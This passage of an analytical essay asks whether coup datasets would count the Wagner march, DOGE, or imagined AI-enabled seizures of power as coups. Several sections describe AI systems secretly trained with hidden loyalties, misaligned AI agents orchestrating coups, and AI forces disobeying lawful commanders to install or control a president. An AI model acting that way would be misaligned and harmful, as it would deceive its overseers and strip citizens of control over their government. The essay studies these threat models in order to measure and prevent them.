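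The Penn State coders' rule gives a fairly clear answer, because Prigozhin had no acknowledged rank in the security services. Powell and Thyne's phrase "within the state apparatus" leaves more room, and one of their entries offers a partial precedent. In April 1992, President Najibullah of Afghanistan fell when some of his own generals and party colleagues turned against him together with a militia that his government had armed and paid. Aksoy and colleagues report that the Powell-Thyne data list this as a successful coup, but they reject it because the leader of the group that removed Najibullah had already defected. (Their appendix names that group as the Taliban, which did not yet exist.)

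The precedent would be closer if serving Russian officers had helped to plan the march. The *New York Times* reported, citing US officials, that General Sergei Surovikin, a former commander of Russia's forces in Ukraine, knew about it in advance. Advance knowledge would not show that he took part, however, and no prominent commander openly joined Prigozhin.

The target matters more than Wagner's status, because the march fails Powell and Thyne's definition either way if Prigozhin was not trying to remove Putin. Prigozhin said he wanted to hold Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, to account, and denied wanting to overthrow the government. Forcing a president to dismiss ministers does not meet the definition, as in the case of Argentina in 1959.

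The best evidence against Prigozhin's account is that his column kept driving toward Moscow after Putin had called the revolt treason on national television. By then he was openly defying the president, and success might have left Putin with little authority. But Prigozhin stopped before reaching the city and accepted a deal that left Putin in office. Five days later, Putin received him and his commanders in the Kremlin, which would be unusual treatment for people who had just tried to depose him. On this evidence, "mutiny" is the better label under Powell and Thyne's rules.

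Under the Cline Center's rules, Wagner's legal status would affect only the type of coup a coder assigned. The rebel type fits well, since Wagner was an organized armed group that had broken with the government and was fighting its forces. The coder would still need to find a credible threat to the leaders' hold on power and an effort to displace them. Removing two military chiefs might not meet those requirements, but capturing the capital surely would.

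### Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency, 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency by executive order to cut spending and staff. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and the largest donor to Trump's campaign, directed its work in practice. Within two weeks, its staff had gained access to the Treasury's payment system and begun to dismantle the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

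Some scholars called this a coup. The historian Timothy Snyder argued in the essay *Of Course It's a Coup* that whoever controls a government's computers controls the government, and so no longer needs soldiers to occupy its buildings. The political scientist Seth Masket also called it a coup, stressing that a private citizen was taking over government offices.

The democracy scholars Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way instead warned in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2025 that the United States could slide into "competitive authoritarianism", in which an elected government uses the state against its opponents but still holds elections. This can happen without anyone overthrowing the president. The Center for Systemic Peace labeled the start of Trump's second term a "presidential coup", which makes Trump the main actor rather than Musk.

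Under Powell and Thyne's rules, a private citizen acting alone cannot carry out a coup, so Masket's point about Musk's status weakens the case for the label. But the White House said that Musk was a special government employee, a temporary position limited to 130 days a year, so he was probably a state insider by Powell and Thyne's standard, although not by the Penn State coders' narrower one. The White House later told a court that he was only an adviser with no authority to make decisions, which contradicted Trump's statements that Musk led the department. However, an adviser can still hold a position in the state.

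The event clearly fails Powell and Thyne's test for the target, since Musk was not trying to unseat Trump. Snyder's argument about computers does not change this. Powell and Thyne's definition does not require tanks or the seizure of buildings, so seizing payment systems could be part of a coup, but only if someone used it to remove the chief executive.

The case is harder to code under the Cline Center's wider test for targets. USAID and a Treasury bureau are not the highest level of the executive branch. Congress is a possible target, because it had created USAID by law and approved the money that the new department refused to spend. A coder could see this as an attempt to displace Congress's authority over spending. But Congress continued to meet and could have passed laws to stop the cuts. Its majority chose not to, and in July 2025 Congress approved some of the cuts. It therefore looks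 more like a legislature that failed to defend its powers than one that someone else disabled.

In March 2025, a federal judge found that Musk and his department had probably violated the Constitution in closing USAID, partly because Musk had exercised the powers of a senior official without Senate confirmation. Ten days later, an appeals court suspended the judge's order, concluding that the government was likely to win. A coder could treat some of the department's acts as irregular without settling the whole dispute, but many illegal acts by governments are not coups.

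Trump's consent is the strongest reason not to call this Musk's coup. Trump created the department, defended it publicly and could dismiss its leader at any time. Musk left at the end of May 2025 and soon quarreled openly with Trump, who kept control of the government. But consent does not make an illegal act legal. If the department had disabled Congress on Trump's orders, the Cline Center could have recorded an auto-coup, with Trump as the perpetrator and Musk as his agent.

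### What brings an outsider's event onto a list

The table compares the codes in the published lists with the results the written rules imply. "Rule" marks a result based only on the written definition.

| Event | Soldiers or officials involved | Powell and Thyne | Systemic Peace project | Cline Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras 1911 | None at the start | Rule: not a coup | Rule: removal by rebels | Rule: realized coup |
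| Comoros 1978 | None at the start | Rule: not a coup | Successful coup | Realized coup, no type |
| Comoros 1995 | Some Comorian soldiers joined | Rule: depends on when they joined | Attempted coup | Realized coup, no type |
| Equatorial Guinea 2004 | None known | Rule: not a coup | Attempted coup | Conspiracy, dissident |
| Fiji 2000 | Special forces soldiers | Listed as a coup attempt | Apparently missing from the 2007 list | Realized coup, military and dissident |
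| Russia 2023 | Disputed | Rule: not a coup unless Putin was the target | List ends in 2021 | Rule: depends on the target |
| United States 2025 | Musk, as a temporary employee | Rule: not a coup | List ends in 2021 | Rule: probably not a coup |

As expected, Powell and Thyne count the businessman's coup in Fiji because serving soldiers helped him. The Cline Center, also as expected, classifies neither its Equatorial Guinea entry nor its Maldives entry as a military or palace coup.

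The Systemic Peace entries fit their definition worst. Despite the Marshalls' elite requirement, the older list includes an attempt led by a French mercenary and another by an exile and two foreign soldiers of fortune. It also records an attempted coup in Benin on January 16, 1977, with eight deaths and an "unspecified" leader. Denard led that raid too, flying in with several dozen men who fought in the largest city for a few hours and left. The same list omits the 1989 takeover by his presidential guard, although he was much more of an insider then.

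Powell and Thyne also depart from the pattern by including the French-led overthrow of Bokassa in 1979. Marshall also codes it as a successful coup and lists the exiled David Dacko as its leader. Listing a local politician as the leader makes a foreign operation look domestic, as Atthoumani's name does for the Comoros.

Older datasets show the same gap between definitions and practice. Gregor Ferguson explicitly accepted mercenaries as perpetrators, but Powell and Thyne's percentages imply that they rejected only one event from his list, and about five from the Marshalls' list, as the work of foreign governments or mercenaries. Researchers studying private seizures of power therefore cannot rely on a dataset's definition to tell whether it includes them, and should search the entries for names such as Denard and Mann.

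## Would a seizure of power by an AI developer count as a coup?

Writers on AI generally use "coup" more broadly than people who compile coup datasets do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely perpetrators. Only the military officials fit Powell and Thyne's definition well, because heads of state cannot unseat themselves and the leader of an AI project usually holds no position in the state.

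In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview about the report, Davidson divides coups into two main types. In a military coup, officers bring about an "abrupt and illegal shift of power". In an executive coup, or self-coup, a head of state removes the checks on their power, often over many years. His main example is Venezuela, where it is hard to say when the process became a coup. He also discusses how the head of an AI company might seize power. His usage is close to the Cline Center's, which also covers self-coups and coups by outsiders but requires a coup to be sudden.

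Other writers use "coup" more broadly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean military's 1973 overthrow of President Salvador Allende. It suggests that a misaligned AI agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, might someday orchestrate a similar event remotely. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, uses "tech coup" for the gradual transfer of public functions to technology companies. According to You On AI's *The Tech Coup*, critics object that the companies never planned this and acquired the functions as a side effect of their growth. If the critics are right, the process also fails the Cline Center's requirement of an organized effort.

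*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines power concentration by its result: AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people", in a way that others cannot meaningfully reverse. The paper lists coups as one route to this outcome, along with democratic backsliding and corporate capture of governing bodies. This definition suits people who want to prevent the worst outcomes, but it could not be used to compile a list of coups. It would miss failed coups, which give no one lasting power, and could miss coups that replace one dictator with another without making most people less powerful.

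### Five imagined takeovers

The table applies the three definitions to five cases based on this literature. It assumes that each takeover succeeds and lasts for months.

| Scenario | Powell-Thyne data | Cline Center data | Systemic Peace data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head of state uses loyal AI forces to stay in power illegally | Not a coup, because nobody tries to unseat the chief executive | Realized auto-coup, if coders can find a sudden and illegal step | Not on the coup list; on the separate record if the leader imposes an autocratic regime |
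| Officers use AI-controlled weapons to remove the president | Successful coup, because insiders openly and illegally unseat the chief executive | Realized military coup | Successful coup, if the officers count as elites and policies change |
| A company head uses a hidden loyalty in military systems to remove the president | Not a coup, unless a state insider helps to begin it | Realized dissident coup | Probably not a coup, unless the company head belongs to the political elite |
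| A company defeats the state with an automated force of its own | Not a coup, because the perpetrators are outsiders | Realized coup, of the dissident or rebel type | Probably a removal by rebel forces |
| A company gains control lawfully and gradually while officials keep their posts | Not a coup, because the means are legal and nobody loses office | Not a coup, because the change is neither sudden nor irregular | Not a coup, because nobody seizes power by force |

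When a head of state is the perpetrator, the illegal act may be hard to identify. Davidson told AXRP that current law might allow a government to program military robots to follow only the president's instructions. Buying and programming the robots would then be legal, even if it made a takeover possible. The coup would begin when the president first used them illegally, for instance to stop the legislature from meeting.

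This kind of takeover might not appear in any of the three datasets if it happened in an autocracy, which is where Davidson considers an executive coup most likely. Davidson thinks that countries such as China and Russia face a very large risk because their leaders already have so much power, but adds that in China an executive coup might only cement the existing system. A dictator who replaces reluctant officials and police with loyal AI systems does not displace an independent legislature or court. The Marshalls' self-coup indicator requires the leader to impose an autocratic regime, but in an autocracy one already exists.

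Officers who remove a president with AI-controlled weapons carry out an ordinary military coup. The only difficulty is that AI might let a general act without human followers. The Cline Center accepts a single "person", and Powell and Thyne set no minimum number, but Marshall and Marshall require a "faction", which normally means more than one person.

The company head in the third scenario relies on a hidden loyalty, meaning that someone has secretly trained an AI system to serve one person's interests while it appears to work normally for everyone else. Controlling the army's weapons does not make the company head a member of the armed forces. Powell and colleagues quote a 2014 definition by Naunihal Singh that requires a coalition with "some portion of a country's armed forces, police, or paramilitary forces". Although military drones are the armed forces' equipment, they are not members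 of a coalition.

One accomplice in the government could make the seizure count as a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, as the soldiers who joined George Speight did in Fiji. Davidson expects that the people who handle procurement and set up the software would be best placed to influence whom military robots obey. A procurement officer who let compromised software through would count as a perpetrator inside the state only if they knew it was compromised. It is harder to predict whether the Systemic Peace dataset would include the seizure. Its compilers might list a company head's coup, even though it fits their definition poorly, because the project's older list includes attempts led by mercenaries.

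A company could also fight the state directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a non-state actor might build an automated military from scratch. Such an attack would look more like a rebellion than a coup, or like an invasion if the company were foreign. If a Californian company seized a small island state, Cline Center coders could not easily call it a foreign-backed coup, because their codebook reserves that type for foreign powers. The dissident type would also fit badly if none of the perpetrators had ever lived there, so the coders might have to use "other".

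Control gained lawfully and gradually does not count as a coup under any of the three definitions, although it may change a government profoundly. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that as firms such as the data company Palantir work their way into government departments, AI "diminishes and reconfigures the nature of the state itself". Singh and Reuel's *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* describes a more mixed relationship, in which states and AI companies can strengthen as well as erode each other's power. Neither account gives a coder a date on which someone seized power. Christian Bjørnskov and Martin Rode's definition is especially strict about timing, because it requires the takeover attempt to happen "in less than seven days".

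A coder can test whether the change is still lawful by asking what would happen if a minister rejected the company's advice. If the minister could cancel the contract and accept some disruption, officials would still be in charge. But if the company threatened to shut down pension payments or air defenses until the minister gave way, its control would rest on coercion. The Cline Center's coders could then date a coup to the threat, even if the company had spent ten years acquiring the contracts legally.

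### Contractors and nationalized projects

Under Powell and Thyne's definition, whether a company head's seizure of power counts as a coup often depends on whether the company is part of the state. They describe insiders as members of the military and security services or "civilian members of government". A government contract does not place the head of an AI company in either group. As with the Wagner Group, public money and military work are not enough to settle whether the company is part of the state.

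A dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic over the military use of AI gives some evidence of how governments see AI companies. On February 27, according to ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security". Until then, the government had applied this label only to firms with ties to hostile governments. Hegseth was treating Anthropic as an untrustworthy outside supplier. A coder could reasonably conclude that a company in this position is outside the state apparatus, however much the armed forces use its products.

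Nationalization would move an AI developer inside the state, but governments can take control of a company in many ways. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A coder needs to know who appoints the project's leader, who can dismiss them, and whether the leader holds public office. The answers can be mixed. The US government owns the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, for example, but the University of California ran it under contract for decades. If the leader of a similarly structured AI project attempted a coup, Powell and Thyne would have to decide whether a contractor who runs a government facility is a civilian member of government. The Penn State coders would exclude that leader because they have no military or security rank.

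Individuals may have a different status from their companies. In June 2025, the US Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They would arguably pass Powell and Thyne's test for perpetrators, while the chief executives of those companies, who have far more control over the AI systems, would not. It would be odd to classify a company's seizure of power as a coup only because one of its executives held a part-time commission. A coder could avoid this by asking whether the executive used their military position in the takeover.

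The insider rule could also make the Powell-Thyne data misleading if a government nationalized its leading AI companies. The same act by the same person would then count as a coup attempt instead of being excluded. Davidson thinks a single national project with strong built-in checks could reduce the risk of a coup compared with today's weak controls, although several regulated projects would probably be safer still. If Davidson is right, nationalization might lower the real danger while adding a new kind of event to the data.

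### When a hidden takeover becomes overt

Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt only if someone visibly moves to claim power, but a hidden loyalty works only while nobody knows about it. Whether a plan that relies on one counts as an attempt depends on how far it has gone when someone discovers it.

Davidson imagines that researchers might expose a hidden loyalty five years later with a new testing method. If nobody had used the loyalty by then, Powell and Thyne would have no event to record. The Cline Center could list a conspiracy, and the Marshalls a discovered or alleged plot. But a coder would also need evidence that the company planned to take over the government, because an owner might want a biased AI system for money or political influence. Davidson accuses Elon Musk of changing the instructions of Grok, a chatbot, so that it promotes political views Musk likes. Even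 if the accusation is true, changing a chatbot's instructions in this way is not an attempt to remove a president.

It is less clear whether the company attempts a coup when it installs the compromised system in the army. For the Cline Center, that depends on whether the company has acted "against a target". Although the company has by then acted inside the military, installing the system resembles recruiting sympathetic officers, which coders normally treat as part of a plot rather than an attempt. It would be more consistent to date the attempt from when the systems first disobey their lawful commanders or threaten someone on the company's behalf.

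Even then, coders could mistake the attempt for a software fault or a foreign government's hack, since either could make drones ignore orders. A public demand from the company would resolve the doubt. Without one, a coder would need the training records and the messages that the systems received, which the company would have a strong motive to delete.

The requirement of a visible move also reflects how coups have usually worked. Davidson draws on Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that the plotters' main task is to convince other soldiers that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station and announce their victory because soldiers want to be on the winning side. Coders can therefore expect any serious attempt to involve publicity. But if AI forces already obey the plotter, the plotter doesn't need to convince them and could threaten the president privately, without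 telling anyone else.

A fully hidden takeover of this kind would never enter the Powell-Thyne data, even if it succeeded completely. Powell and Thyne's rules against counting plots and after-the-fact allegations would therefore exclude some of the most serious cases. Coders could instead accept evidence that emerges later if it shows a specific act against the chief executive and not just a plan.

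### A president who remains in name

Suppose a company head uses control of the army's weapons to give the president orders, and the president obeys and stays in office. Powell and Thyne's definition requires an attempt "to unseat the sitting executive", and the company head has not unseated the president in the ordinary sense of the word. Powell and Thyne also did not count the South Vietnamese purge of 1964 as a coup attempt, and it too left the president in place.

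Powell and Thyne's test for success, however, also counts perpetrators who rule through agents, and a president who follows a company's orders could be described as its agent. But that test concerns who rules after an attempt, so there must still be an attempt to unseat someone. The test clearly covers a company head who deposes one president and installs another. To count a case in which the president merely obeys, a coder would have to argue that the chief executive is whoever really holds the highest executive power, and that the company head has taken that role from the president.

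The argument is plausible, but it would require coders to judge how independent a president is, which they can otherwise avoid under the target rule. Many presidents depend on generals, foreign governments or rich supporters, so a coder would need proof of a sudden change, such as an order that the president refused to give one day and gave under threat the next.

Marshall and Marshall require the seizure of "executive authority and office", so a takeover that leaves the president in office appears not to meet their definition. The Cline Center's rule is the clearest for this case because it also covers perpetrators who "render powerless" their target. The Center would list the takeover as a realized coup if a coder could establish that the president no longer made the decisions.

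A hidden takeover also makes it hard to start Powell and Thyne's seven-day count. The count could begin on any of several dates:

- the day the company installs the compromised systems
- the day it first uses them against the president
- the day the president gives in
- the day the public finds out.

The day the president gives in is the best starting date, because from then on the perpetrator decides what the government does. The installation date is too early, because the perpetrator could seize power but does not yet hold it, like a general who commands the capital's garrison. The date of public discovery is too late, since a company might have governed secretly for a year by then. If engineers regained control of the weapons five days after the president gave in, Powell and Thyne would code the event as a failed attempt, provided that they accepted it as overt. The Marshalls would use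 the same starting date but require a month in power for the coup to count as successful.

### An AI system as the perpetrator

The Cline Center requires a coup to have "some person or persons who initiated the coup". If an AI system took over a government on its own initiative, the event would fail this criterion, since no legal system treats an AI as a person. Coders could not use the codebook's "other" type, which covers perpetrators whose identity is unknown, because an event must meet all five criteria before they choose a type.

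Although people at the developer trained the system and released it, they did not initiate a coup by doing so carelessly. To initiate a coup is to begin an effort to take power. Similarly, an army that fails to guard its weapons does not initiate the coup that thieves carry out with them. The other two datasets, Powell and Thyne's and the Marshalls', would also exclude the event because they require "elites", and the word refers to people, even if an AI system does much of a government's work.

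The result changes when people act for the AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a misaligned agent that coordinates something like the Chilean coup from a distance. If the agent persuaded or paid officers to arrest the president, the officers would be the perpetrators. Powell and Thyne count an attempt with outside backing as a coup if state insiders carry it out, as in Iran in 1953. The officers would not need to know that their backer was an AI, but a dataset that listed only the officers would omit the main cause.

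In a more complicated case, Davidson points out, a president might stage a self-coup with AI forces that seem loyal but are secretly misaligned, and the AI might later replace the president. The Cline Center would record the president's auto-coup but would have no way to record the AI's takeover, even though the takeover would matter far more.

Coders might also be unable to tell an AI acting alone from one with a hidden loyalty. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, noted that the two look much alike, because in both cases an AI system conceals whose goals it serves. If the army's AI systems turned on the government and the company's leader denied any involvement, the leader could be lying or telling the truth. Under the Cline Center's rules, the event would be a coup only if the leader was lying. Coders would do best to keep it as a candidate event until investigators found out how the developer had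 trained the systems.

### Should the definition be wider?

Supporters of a narrow definition can argue that a new rule would make decades of research based on lists of coups by insiders harder to compare with later work. How much harder depends on how many past events the wider rule would add. Adding all 214 events that Powell and Thyne rejected because of their perpetrators would enlarge the original list by 47 percent, mostly with insurgencies. A rule that admitted only small, organized groups of outsiders would add far fewer, and a rule for AI developers alone would so far add none.

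The other main argument for a narrow definition is that events with different perpetrators probably have different causes, as Powell and colleagues expect. An officer's coup usually depends on what other soldiers believe and want. A company-led seizure might depend on how well the government tests its AI systems, how many suppliers it has, and whether the company's staff would expose the plan.

This argument is correct about company-led seizures, but it also creates a problem for the narrow definition, because the perpetrator's job is a poorer guide to how a coup works once AI can replace soldiers. If a general removes the president with AI-controlled weapons, soldiers' loyalties may matter just as little. Powell and Thyne would still list the event beside the barracks coups of the 1960s, though its causes might have more in common with those of a company-led seizure.

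The argument for a wider definition is that when a small group illegally takes control of a government, citizens lose the power to choose and remove their rulers, whether the group's leader is a colonel or a chief executive. Ordinary speakers would surely call both events coups. Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba argue that people use the word partly to express outrage at violations of public sovereignty, and that scholars' attempts to define it precisely have not changed this.

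A defender of the narrow definition can reply that excluding an event from a coup dataset does not imply that it is less harmful. Powell and Thyne, for example, exclude revolutions and foreign invasions without suggesting that these matter less. Classifying events by their harm would also make it difficult to add only company-led seizures. Stead and Hobbs's category includes severe economic disempowerment and the capture of governing bodies by corporations, and few people would want a list of coups to contain every such case.

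Widening the definition matters more in law, where the label has direct consequences. The US restriction on foreign aid, for example, depends on the military's part in a takeover. If a company used the army's drones to remove a president and no soldier took part, lawyers could argue about whether "the military" had acted. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by naming seizures by private actors, as African leaders did for mercenaries.

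The insider rule is still useful for studying past coups, and the Cline Center offers a broader list. Neither approach records whether soldiers or AI systems carried out a seizure, but compilers could add a column for this without changing their definitions. Researchers could then compare a general's AI-enabled coup with ordinary military coups, and with a company's AI-enabled seizure if the dataset included one.

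### Why the old base rates do not carry over

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of an event among comparable past cases. The original Powell-Thyne data contain 457 attempts in 61 years, or about 7.5 a year. Dividing by the 167 countries that the Systemic Peace data covered in 2021 gives roughly 4.5 percent per country each year. This figure is crude even for ordinary coups, because they are concentrated in certain countries. Powell and Thyne record none in the United States, where several of the leading AI developers are based.

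The figure has a more basic flaw when applied to a company-led seizure, because the Powell-Thyne data exclude attempts by outsiders acting alone. Such attempts could become more common without changing the rate. The definition keeps AI companies off the list unless insiders help them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three kinds of perpetrator (AI developers, heads of state and military officials), and only military officials can appear in these data without special circumstances. A forecaster who used the Powell-Thyne rate for all AI-enabled coups would be estimating the risk from the other two with data that leave them out.

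The probability of a successful company-led coup is the product of three others:

P(success) = P(a company becomes able to try) × P(it tries, if able) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

Past coups provide no direct evidence about the first term. They provide little evidence about the second, because no company has yet had AI systems that could take over a large state. One would expect no attempts so far whether company leaders were very willing to seize power or not willing at all.

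An estimate of the third term from a coup dataset depends heavily on which events a forecaster chooses. In the Cline Center's data, 16 percent of dissident coups succeeded, compared with 56 percent of military coups. A company head would count as a dissident. But most dissidents did not control the army's weapons or have AI systems to plan for them, so 16 percent may be much too low. The military rate comes from coups in which soldiers chose to cooperate, and it could be too high or too low.

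A small part of an army can carry out a coup if the rest does nothing. Davidson suggests that the same could be true of AI forces if 10 percent were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent stayed inactive in a crisis. But the inaction may have a different cause. Soldiers often stay inactive because they don't know what their colleagues will do, while an AI system's response would depend largely on its training. A government could require systems that actively resist an illegal order. Davidson also proposes using AI from two companies in each military robot, so that one system could shut the robot down if the other misbehaved. How often soldiers stayed inactive in past coups would be a poor guide to how AI forces would behave under either arrangement.

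When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson answered 10 percent but called the number "very made up". Davidson reached it by thinking through the steps rather than by counting past coups. Two steps with a probability of 40 percent each would give 16 percent, which Davidson treated as roughly the same range. Davidson then wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because either a company or the executive branch might stage the coup. The Powell-Thyne data cannot be used to test this estimate because they exclude self-coups and company-led seizures. Measuring the steps would provide better evidence. For example, one team could hide a loyalty in an AI system to see how often independent testers find it.
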